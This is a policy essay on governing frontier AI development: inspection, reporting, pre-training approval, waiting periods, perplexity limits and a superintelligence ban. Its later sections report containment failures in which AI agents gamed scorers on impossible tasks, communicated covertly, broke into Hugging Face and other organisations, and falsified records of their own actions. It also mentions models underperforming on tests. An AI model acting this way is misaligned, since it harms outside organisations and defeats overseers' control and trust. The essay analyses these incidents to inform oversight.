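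Federal rules require the operator to give resident inspectors an office and the same immediate access that regular employees have, subject to security and safety checks. Employees may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming unless the inspector asks them to. The inspectors do not run the plant and normally can't close it on their own authority, but they report to an agency that can fine the operator, order changes, or suspend its licence. They check the plant against specific requirements in its licence, including which safety equipment must work and when the operator must shut the reactor down if it doesn't.

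Bank supervision relies more on documents and judgment. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has long kept teams of examiners at the largest ones. By law, they can examine all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. They review loans, models and internal controls, then tell management what to fix. Their findings are mostly confidential, and a bank that gives them legally privileged documents keeps the privilege against everyone else. If the bank fails to act, the agency can order it to stop a practice, fine it, or remove its executives.

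The evaluators now working inside AI companies have none of this authority. Apollo's team is at OpenAI under a four-month agreement and has no legal right of entry. Evaluators cannot compel a company to hand over documents or answer questions, and no agency enforces their recommendations. They also lack a technical standard comparable to a reactor's licence conditions, so if an evaluator and a company disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, no rule settles the dispute.

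A statute could give inspectors the right of entry fairly quickly, and bank law shows how it could protect commercial secrets. Technical standards will take longer. The comparison with nuclear plants and banks also weakens the claim that inspection can work without licensing or enforcement powers. Nuclear plants and national banks need the government's permission to operate, and their inspectors work for agencies that can restrict them. Giving AI evaluators the standing of nuclear inspectors would require much of that enforcement power too.

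### Does reporting change anything without the power to act?

Miranda Bogen, who founded CDT's AI Governance Lab, told The Deep View in September that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", Broadband Breakfast reports. She pointed to the limits of outside checks in finance and aviation. Delaney and colleagues say that reporting alone is not enough either, and that its value depends on whether regulators can assess what they receive. Ramzanali and Lenhart want a new expert agency to enforce safety testing and transparency rules.

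Even strong legal powers may achieve little if regulators are slow to use them. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had been slow to see how vulnerable the bank was and had failed to make it fix the problems quickly enough.

Information can lead companies to change their behaviour even if no regulator orders them to. Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA, which has no power to punish anyone. NASA passes warnings about hazards to the people who can remove them. A similar system could help AI companies. Anthropic discovered only after OpenAI's case became public that its own models had broken into outside systems, although the first intrusion was in April. A confidential report about the warning signs at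 OpenAI might have prompted other companies to check earlier.

Charnock and colleagues add that reports leave a written record that regulators can check later claims against, and that people tend to work more carefully when they expect an audit. Compulsory reporting would therefore probably help most with problems that a company has missed or neglected but would want to fix. It would help much less when a company understands a danger and continues anyway, because the state would know about the danger but would need some other law to act on it.

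### Can companies comply on paper and hide the substance?

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders without access to a company's models and systems can hardly verify its reports, but they think companies have only weak incentives to mislead because a false statement stays on the record. This seems too optimistic. A truthful report of weak safeguards could bring bad publicity or delay a valuable project, while California's penalty for a violation is at most $1 million. A company can also mislead without lying, by describing its monitoring at length and leaving out how often the monitors fail, or by avoiding a test whose result it would have to disclose. Charnock and colleagues themselves note that pressure to publish may discourage self-examination.

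The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio shows that a company can mislead its regulator even when inspectors are stationed on site. In March 2002, workers found that leaking acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had prepared an order to shut the plant for inspection by the end of 2001, but accepted a delay of several weeks after the operator offered assurances. The operator later admitted that employees had made false statements to the NRC, and paid $28 million to avoid prosecution.

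The nuclear system had inspectors on site, legal access and real penalties, and it still nearly missed the damage. A system that relied on written reports from AI companies would miss more. Supporters can reasonably reply that their measures are meant to work together. An auditor can ask for the raw test results behind a summary, an evaluator can see which tests the company avoided, and an employee can say that management ignored the results. The IAPS requirement to explain missing evidence also helps, because others can check the company's explanation.

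For outside inspection to work, inspectors need access to the systems themselves and the right to choose what they examine. If the company selects the documents, schedules the interviews and decides which changes are significant, it can satisfy every formal requirement without revealing much. The first cross-company review of internal models, which METR published in May 2026, depended on voluntary access from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. If access remained voluntary, the companies with the most to hide would be the most likely to refuse. A law could require access and penalise companies that obstruct it.

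## The case for government power to block or slow training

An inspector with full access to an AI company can find a serious danger and still lack the power to make the company stop. Some lawmakers, researchers and AI executives therefore want a public authority to be able to refuse or delay a training run, or to stop a company from using a finished model internally.

The main argument for this power is that waiting until a model has been trained may be too late. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that people often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even deployed it. By then a thief may already have copied the parameters, so anyone who wants to prevent such harm has to judge the training run beforehand, from indirect evidence.

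Automated research would leave officials even less time. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* describes a scenario from Tom Davidson of Forethought Research, in which companies run thousands or millions of copies of an AI system that does research as well as a top human scientist. One estimate, based on interviews with AI researchers, is that progress could become two to twenty times as fast. This wide range reflects people's expectations, since nobody has observed such a speed-up. But if a new generation of models took only 30 days, three could pass between the quarterly reports that California's law normally requires, and officials would be reading about a model the company had already replaced.

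### Approval before a training run begins

Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes something close to a licence for training, which governments would introduce in steps. At first, companies would only have to notify the government of large runs. As models became more dangerous, companies would have to submit a safety case for each run, and eventually they would need a regulator's approval.

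The trigger would be a planned run of more than 10^26 FLOP, a threshold that Belfield expects to rise over time so that it covers only a few systems. A run of 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which already exceeds the EU's threshold, would need no approval. For a larger run, the full system would work roughly like this:

1. The company tells the regulator what it plans to train and how much computing it will use.
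2. It submits evidence about the abilities and risks it expects, its security, and its plans for testing the model.
3. Independent assessors comment on the safety case.
4. The regulator decides whether the risks are low enough. If it can't be assured of that, the run doesn't go ahead.
5. Auditors check reports of computing use at large data centres for runs that nobody declared. The authorities halt any they find, and may penalise both the developer and the data centre.

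Governments could also restrict access to large numbers of advanced chips to companies that take part, which would give the regulator some leverage before a training run starts. Belfield compares the system to the approvals regulators already require for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. He thinks the burden would be small because only a few companies can carry out frontier runs, and each does so once or twice a year.

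The threshold is a weak point. Belfield accepts that his case depends on computing power continuing to drive progress, and that better algorithms would weaken it. Suppose the computing needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year. An ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in two years, far below the threshold, and raising the threshold would widen the gap. Such efficiency gains may already be happening. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi quotes a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, who thinks more efficient use of computing accounts for a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

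A regulator can judge a company's preparations for a training run, even though no company can prove that a model will be safe before it exists. For example, the regulator can check whether the company's monitors caught bad behaviour in the previous model and whether staff can stop the run quickly. It could also approve only part of the run and ask for new evidence before approving the rest.

### Amodei's five principles

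Amodei's November 2026 essay contains the broadest plan from the head of a frontier company. He wants legislation to include at least five elements, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) summarises:

1. **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess the risks before they train an advanced model or deploy it internally. Independent auditors would check the assessments.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block any that it considered unsafe.
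3. **Embedded evaluators.** These outsiders would judge whether a company's safety practices are adequate and confirm that the practices work as described.
4. **Speed limits.** A company would have to wait before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones, so as to prevent full recursive self-improvement.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* describes this as a halt to development once a model passes set limits.

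Only the power to block, the waiting period and the safety thresholds would take decisions away from the company.

Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and he wants companies that comply to remain liable for harm from failing to take reasonable care. thezvi agrees with both points but doubts that the risk assessments and tests would have much force. A company such as xAI or Meta could probably write a report that met the legal requirements without being candid, and it isn't clear who would decide whether the report was good enough.

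Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI supports many of the proposals but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. The only federal bill its lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft with a high bar for blocking dangerous models. As a test, Bullock suggests that someone write the strong bill the essay describes and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports the bill.

Amodei still opposes a general pause, partly because he believes that companies can build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain how the company would find out that it was wrong. Legal thresholds would help because the decision to stop would no longer depend on a company changing its mind about its own product.

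### What a waiting period would change

According to Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*, Amodei suggests an initial wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities. An agency could extend the wait substantially. During the wait, the company could not use the model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models.

If each new model must finish its wait before it helps to build the next, the number of generations in a year is:

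generations per year = 365 ÷ (days to develop a model + days of waiting)

Suppose a new model could help produce its successor in 30 days. With no wait, there would be about 12 generations a year. A 14-day wait for each generation would reduce this to about 8, a 60-day wait to about 4 and a 90-day wait to about 3. Thirty days is a fast but plausible assumption. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, from February 2026, estimated that models had been arriving every three to four months and that, even on a cautious view, automated research might shorten this to one or two. The table also includes a much faster case and one close to the pace in early 2026.

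| Wait | 7 days to develop a model | 30 days | 105 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52 generations a year | 12 | 3.5 |
| 14 days | 17 | 8 | 3.1 |
| 60 days | 5.4 | 4 | 2.2 |
| 90 days | 3.8 | 3 | 1.9 |

A mandatory 90-day wait between model generations would limit a company to no more than about four generations a year, however quickly it could build them. The faster development became, the more the wait would slow it. The wait is therefore a reasonable safeguard against sudden runaway progress, and it would burden companies relatively little if that never happened.

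If development took 30 days, adding a wait of 60 to 90 days would mean a new generation every three to four months, the same pace that Hyperdimensional described before any further acceleration. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI still considers these waits too short. He told TechCrunch that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating". He could be right even if new generations came no more often, because each could be a larger improvement than the last.

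Research would also continue during the wait. A company could keep using older models, run experiments and save the results for its next training run. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help. If, on that basis, research goes half as fast without the newest model, a 120-day cycle would include 30 days of work at full speed and a 90-day wait equivalent to 45 more, for a total of 75. The wait would cut the number of model generations by three-quarters but the amount of research by only 37.5%. If the new model made research ten times as fast, the same wait would cut research by about two-thirds. The wait therefore has more effect when each new model helps research more, which is also when the danger is greatest.

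A company could also develop several lines of models in parallel. With a 90-day wait and 30 days of development, four lines with staggered start dates would produce a new model every month. No model could help build another until its wait had ended, so a chain of models, each helping to build the next, would still advance only about three times a year. But researchers could apply what they learned from one line to the others without using the waiting model. The company would have to divide its chips among the lines, which would limit this tactic but not rule it out.

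The exemption for safety work may be the hardest part to police. Staff need to use a new model during the wait to learn much about its risks, but some safety work also improves capabilities. For example, if the model finds flawed tasks in a training environment, fixing them makes the next model less likely to cheat and probably better at the tasks too. A workable exemption would need separate accounts for approved projects, logs of what the model produced, and a rule on whether that output may enter later training data.

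Anthropic's 14-day trial will test whether a company can enforce such a distinction. Amodei says the company may lengthen the wait, and that even two weeks is enough to prevent a new model from immediately starting work on its successor. A two-week wait would cut 12 generations a year to 8, but would make little difference if each model took three or four months. Anthropic also cannot count on discovering a model's worst behaviour in two weeks. Mythos Preview's most concerning behaviour became known only when staff were using it for ordinary work, and a wait that allows only safety and security research would postpone that work.

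A stricter rule would bar companies from using unreleased models in their internal research. Outsiders could then examine any model used to build its successors. The rule would have kept OpenAI from using GPT-6.1 Astra, whose release it cancelled, to develop later models. But it would give companies a reason to release models too early. Anthropic would have had to choose between a dangerous release of Mythos Preview and not using it for research. If release to a few partners counted, the choice would be easier, but the public would learn much less.

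### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

A threshold limits how far a company can go, rather than how often it can take a step, as a waiting period does. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that frontier developers agree on common limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he argues that developers should not cross the first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a specific milestone, such as a successor to the current method of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

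Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For each token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss:

perplexity = exp(average loss)

Suppose a model gives the correct next token a probability of 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8. The losses are about 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, which average 1.39. The perplexity is exp(1.39), or 4, the same as for a uniform choice among four tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

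OpenAI reports log-perplexity, which is the average loss itself. The last column converts its figures, assuming that it uses natural logarithms.

| Model or level | What OpenAI associates with it | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation | 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | Useful step-by-step reasoning | 0.91 | 2.48 |
| A later model | Groundbreaking results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 |
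| The next range | Further major abilities, as yet unknown | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on how to evaluate models in the 0.68 to 0.70 range, and how to look for flaws in their safety cases, by the time anyone first uses such a model. He thinks AI could conceivably produce a rush of pretraining advances as soon as 2027, too fast for work on alignment and monitoring to keep up.

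A score like this is practical for a regulator because engineers can track it throughout pretraining and could stop a run before it crosses a limit. It also reflects improvements in algorithms, which a compute threshold does not. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes, calls perplexity a natural metric to build limits around.

Perplexity would still be a poor measure on its own. Pachocki acknowledges that it doesn't correspond to any particular task and misses advances outside pretraining, such as the large gains from teaching models to reason step by step. thezvi notes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, even though the later model came almost three years afterward and is far more capable. A company held back by a perplexity limit could put more effort into reinforcement learning instead.

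Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, partly because their models divide text into tokens differently. If two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 200, one that divides the passage into 250 tokens has an average loss of 0.8, while one that divides it into 200 longer tokens has an average loss of 1.0. That difference is more than twice the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, even though the two models predict equally well. Dividing the total loss by the length of the text in bytes would solve this problem. Microsoft could report a comparable score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model because it used OpenAI's tokens and, with permission, OpenAI's test data. A regulator would need its own secret test data, since a company could improve its score by training on the data.

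Nobody knows the lowest possible perplexity score, because some text is inherently unpredictable. Pachocki expects that as models approach this floor, smaller improvements in the score will correspond to larger gains in ability. If so, limits set at equal score intervals would allow increasingly large jumps in ability. Google DeepMind researchers also point out in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* that a low score doesn't establish that a model is accurate.

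Tests of dangerous abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks, measure more directly what a regulator cares about. But a model may detect that it is being tested and deliberately underperform, and tests measure only the abilities their designers thought to look for. A sensible rule would probably set thresholds for compute, perplexity and tested abilities, and require a review when a model crosses any of them.

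OpenAI's proposed limit is not yet specific enough to apply. The proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to Reuters reporting in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (International Business Times, 2026). Pachocki hasn't named a score for the first limit either. The commitment would be voluntary unless a law required it.

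### A ban on superintelligence

In September 2026, Senator Sanders and Representative Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban the development and deployment of artificial superintelligence. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had set rules and a process for reviewing models, according to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports.

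The agency would monitor frontier systems at every stage for dangerous capabilities, supervise the removal of those capabilities, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison. Companies could face forced dissolution, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026).

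Supporters of a ban think regulators can't safely judge models one at a time. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody knows how to reliably determine what dangers a model might pose in future. They fear that Amodei's system would let companies continue dangerous work with a stamp of approval. Some employees of frontier companies agree that development has to stop short of superintelligence. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, endorsed the bill and called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path.

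The same unpredictability makes the ban hard to apply, because nobody can be sure before a run that it will produce superintelligence. In practice, most of the protection would come from the temporary pause and from whatever rules the agency wrote before lifting it. The sponsors' summary doesn't specify how large or capable a system must be to count as "advanced" and fall under the pause.

The definition of superintelligence also varies between accounts of the bill. In the official summary, it covers systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The version quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* covers AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains". If a model matched or exceeded people in 60 out of 100 fields but exceeded them in only 20,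 the first definition could well cover it, while the second would not. Both also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity, but there is no safe way to test for that directly.

### Who must prove what, and how a company could appeal

The proposals differ in how much they leave to an official's judgment.

| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | What someone must show | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
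| Approval of a run | Planned training above 10^26 FLOP | A regulator, with advice from assessors | The company must show that the run is acceptably safe | No special route described |
| Amodei's power to block | An advanced model that does badly in independent tests | The government | That the model is unsafe, to a level of proof still to be settled | No special route described |
| Waiting period | A frontier model with significantly greater capabilities | The law sets the initial wait; an agency can extend it | Nothing for the initial wait; an extension is at the agency's discretion | No special route described |
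| OpenAI's shared limits | An agreed score on perplexity and other measures | The developers together | That monitoring has reached an agreed milestone | None, because the limits are voluntary |
| Ban on superintelligence | A system that meets the bill's definition | A new federal agency, with courts deciding on prison terms | Proof beyond reasonable doubt for a criminal conviction | The ordinary criminal courts; no special route for agency decisions described |

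The burden of proof may matter more than any of the triggers. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Good results on an alignment test may mean only that training taught the model to do well on the test. If a company had to prove its model safe beyond serious doubt, it might never succeed, and the approval system would amount to a ban. But the government could almost never act if it had to prove that a catastrophe was imminent.

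A more practical standard would be stricter for training runs that could do more harm. For a modest run, the company might only have to show that its security and monitoring meet set requirements. For a model close to automating AI research, it might have to show that independent testers had tried to defeat its safeguards and failed. This would still leave room for error, but the company and the regulator would both know what evidence was required.

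Court appeals can be too slow for disputes over training. In the United States, a company can normally ask a federal court to review an agency's final decision, and the judges can overturn it if it is arbitrary or goes beyond the agency's powers. These cases often take months. A company allowed to keep training in the meantime might finish the model before the court ruled, while one forced to stop might lose a valuable project because of an official's mistake. A law could keep the run on hold but require the agency to give written reasons within days and a specialist panel to rule within weeks. If the agency missed its deadline, it would have to let the run continue.

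In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) writes that published thresholds, time limits, clear outcomes and accountability distinguish a proper review from official discretion. She is writing about the federal review of models before release, which President Trump ordered in June 2026 and whose framework the White House says it will keep secret. These requirements would matter even more for training, where the public is less likely to notice an abuse of power.

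### Can a law define recursive self-improvement and capability?

In February 2026, Hyperdimensional argued against legal standards for automated AI research, largely on the grounds that policymakers were unlikely to be able to design good ones yet. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, which had helped its developers monitor and debug its training run. A law that banned AI from contributing to AI development would have prohibited this, even though people were still directing the work. A ban on only *full* recursive self-improvement would be too narrow, because a company could avoid it by keeping one person nominally in charge.

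Requiring human review doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose AI agents make 5,000 changes to a company's training code each week, and 20 experts review them. Each expert has to check 250 changes, which leaves less than ten minutes per change in a 40-hour week. The company could truthfully report that people had reviewed everything, even if they understood very little of it.

Some rules don't require defining when AI research counts as automated. A waiting period, for example, applies whether AI does 10% or 100% of the next round of research. Officials only need to establish that a model is new and significantly more capable, and that the company used it for development. Pachocki makes a similar argument for perplexity, which measures the result regardless of how much of the work people did.

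The phrase "significantly more capable" leaves the same gap that Kwon and Casper found in the reporting laws, since a company could make many updates that are each too small to count. The law could close it by comparing each new version with the last model that completed a wait, so that small gains would add up. If the trigger were a 10% improvement on a set of tests, three updates of 4% each would together trigger a new wait.

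Lawmakers often use a measurable stand-in for something they can't define precisely. Drink-driving laws set a blood alcohol limit without settling exactly when a person becomes unfit to drive. De Mooy gives a closer example from export controls, where the American government published the encryption key lengths it restricted but kept its assessment methods secret. It could similarly publish the compute levels and test scores that trigger a review of an AI model, while keeping the most sensitive tests confidential.

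The comparison with drunk-driving laws is weaker in one respect, because the effect of alcohol on drivers doesn't change from year to year, whereas a test score that indicates danger today may mean little after the next change in training methods. An agency would need the power to update the thresholds without a new statute. Flexible thresholds suit waiting periods and reviews better than prison sentences, because American courts can strike down a criminal law that doesn't give people fair notice of what it forbids. The ban on superintelligence therefore needs the most precise definition, even though precision is hardest to achieve there.

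## Whether serious harm can arise before release

A rule on development is only worth having if a model can do serious harm before the company releases it. This could happen in four ways. A model could act on outside systems during training or testing, a thief could copy it, an employee could misuse it, or the company could use it to speed up AI research until people can no longer supervise the work. Models acted on outside systems several times in 2026. For the other three, the evidence is staff warnings, an undecided criminal case, and measurements of how fast research is moving.

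### Models that reached outside systems

The most serious known case is the break-in at Hugging Face. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could carry out cyberattacks, and it had switched off some safeguards to see their full ability. It meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from one another. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Agents ran their own code on 41 of the server units that handle Hugging Face's datasets, downloaded four private code repositories, and gained administrator-level control of a cluster of machines. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that they also got into four other services, which it does not name. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026) reports that, according to California's attorney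 general, Hugging Face's security team spent two weeks on repairs.

Two staff members of METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety groups, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks, so they looked for ways to trick the automatic scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point worked on assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent. Some agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was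 outside their task.

In about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, an agent had falsified the record of its own actions, though only on a small scale. The investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they used AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to do much of the reading. Their data also missed a small part of the activity. The counts are therefore approximate, but OpenAI's own report is consistent with the main findings.

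OpenAI had several earlier chances to prevent the attack. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of a shared internal service. OpenAI shut that service down, made repairs, and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

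Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. OpenAI's tools flagged suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July. On 20 July staff connected this activity with the attack, and on 21 July, eight days after the attack ended, the company told the public. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, says that by OpenAI's own account the company learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it. OpenAI's report instead attributes the discovery to its own alert and its inquiries to Hugging Face, though in both accounts Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did.

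A shorter disclosure deadline would have changed little, because OpenAI went public a day after making the connection. A duty to report containment failures might have changed more. If OpenAI had been required to report what its team saw around 26 May to a regulator within 15 days, the report would have been due by about 10 June, a month before the attack. California already has a 15-day rule, but it covers loss of control only if someone is killed or injured. An embedded evaluator might also have helped, since OpenAI concedes that the leaders in charge of incident response did not understand the significance of the agents' communications in early July.

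Better monitoring would have been the most direct remedy. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software around its commercial products could cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It also found that its commercial review system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions in the July transcripts it tested. A company may need to remove a model's refusals to measure its capabilities, but the company can still run an independent monitor during the test. A law governing release would not have required a monitor here, because the model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

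IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports a complaint alleging that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June. Infobae describes a foreign government's databases containing health information, so this appears to be the case involving a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The alleged harm is a breach of confidentiality, and any injury to patients would be an inference.

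OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity since the Hugging Face attack. By early October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity and was analysing roughly 50 petabytes of data, according to IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026). If that review is how OpenAI found the Australian case, nobody outside the company could have heard of it before late July. Blocking live internet access during training would have prevented this kind of incident, and a fixed deadline for notifying victims would have required OpenAI to tell them sooner.

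Anthropic disclosed similar failures on 30 July. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, and the first breach was in April. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). At least one breach went undisclosed for about three months, and monitoring evidently missed the breaches at the time. An outside check of the test environment before the first run could have caught the misconfiguration, and a routine review of the logs could have caught the April breach before the later ones.

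METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants companies to log such cases systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst of them, or at least review the investigation.

OpenAI had another lapse in September, when an internal research model gained limited internet access during training. A Reuters item by Singh dates the lapse to 2 September, while the California complaint, as Infobae reports it, gives 20 September. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as resuming on 1 October, 11 days after its pause began. This points to 20 September, so the earlier date is probably an error.

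OpenAI announced the pause five days after the lapse and said it had contained the incident. The monitoring worked, but the automatic stop failed and staff had to halt the run by hand. No government official could realistically have stepped in sooner. Requiring OpenAI to demonstrate a working shutdown before the run would have been more useful.

### How much these incidents prove

The damage so far has arguably been modest. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data and calls the Hugging Face incident the most severe it has found. California's complaint refers to more than 80 occasions on which OpenAI lost control of agents during testing, 27 of which the company had made public. But IBTimes UK points out that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have done no harm outside the company.

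Many of the failures also had ordinary causes. Anthropic's evaluations were misconfigured, and a configuration error gave OpenAI's model internet access in September. OpenAI attributes the July attack to a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents. On this reading, the companies need competent engineers more than a new law.

That is a good argument against treating the incidents as proof that AI is escaping human control, but a weaker one against regulating tests. Safety rules in other industries exist largely because people make ordinary mistakes. OpenAI's mistakes were also hard to eliminate. After the September lapse, it had teams of agents attack its newly strengthened systems, and they found more unknown flaws that let them leave their restricted environments and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws and says it found no easy route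 to the internet that its monitors would have missed.

The limited damage in July is only partly reassuring. The agents had administrator-level control of part of another company's production system while they looked for information about a test. If they had been trying to destroy data, they could have used the same access to do far more damage. This is an inference, but it assumes little beyond what they had already done. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the case a major warning shot, and possibly the last.

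Sceptics add that existing law already applies, and California is now testing that claim. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, neither of which mentions AI. He wants the court to make OpenAI change how it tests models and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and to impose penalties of $2,500 per defendant for each proven violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both named defendants, penalties would total $400,000, though it could count many more. An order to change the tests would matter more than the money. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has identified, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*. No court has ruled on the allegations.

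The state was able to sue over unsafe testing without a new statute, but it did so four months after the attack. Bonta also alleges that when he demanded information, OpenAI sent a 14-page letter about facts it had already disclosed and provided none of the documents he had asked for. Existing law can punish a careless company and perhaps deter others, but it gives officials little chance to notice warning signs like those in May and June.

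### Theft and misuse by insiders

A stolen model could do harm whether or not its developer planned to release it. The thief could remove its safeguards and use it without anyone watching.

The public evidence concerns weak security. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați* reports that five people familiar with OpenAI told Reuters that staff had warned executives and the board about overly broad access to internal documents and poorly checked software tools. Much of the company's code was in one shared repository, where employees could read technical details of projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that the repository did not contain its models' parameters and that it kept its most sensitive projects in separate, restricted systems. One source said that in August OpenAI moved about a quarter of the engineers responsible for its production systems to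 security work.

None of this describes the theft of a finished model, but stolen technical details could still save a rival developer time, and METR counts stolen algorithmic secrets as a danger alongside stolen parameters. The July incident suggests another route to theft, because agents also gained administrator-level access to parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. An agent with enough access might copy a model out or leave a security gap for someone else to exploit. This is also an inference, though OpenAI was concerned enough about possible further trouble to move the saved versions of the model involved into restricted storage.

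Security requirements would have to start during pretraining, as soon as there are parameters worth stealing. Auditors could check who has access and hire specialists to attempt a theft. Reporting alone would help less, and a thief could use a badly protected report on a company's security weaknesses.

The evidence on insiders includes the October arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of placing a recording device in a conference room used by executives. According to Mediafax, court documents also allege that he used an internal AI tool to search for information about executives' trips to Saudi Arabia, and investigators found contacts between him and a member of the Saudi royal family who had tried to recruit him for an AI project. If the allegations are true, an employee used a company's AI against the company, but searching for travel plans is far less serious than the catastrophes that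 worry Apollo Research and METR.

The case for expecting something worse, such as a secret bid for power, rests on motive and opportunity. Companies employ thousands of people, a foreign government may try to recruit some of them, and internal versions of a model may lack the safeguards on the versions customers use. The obvious controls are to limit who can use a model without safeguards, keep logs that the user cannot alter, and require a second person to approve dangerous work. Whistleblower protection matters most when the person misusing the model is an executive, who may control the logs and the approvals.

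### Research that outruns supervision

Using AI to do AI research could make development so fast, and involve people so little, that nobody would notice a dangerous model in time, although the practice is not harmful in itself. The speed can be at least partly measured, and METR published the most detailed attempt to do so on 5 November 2026.

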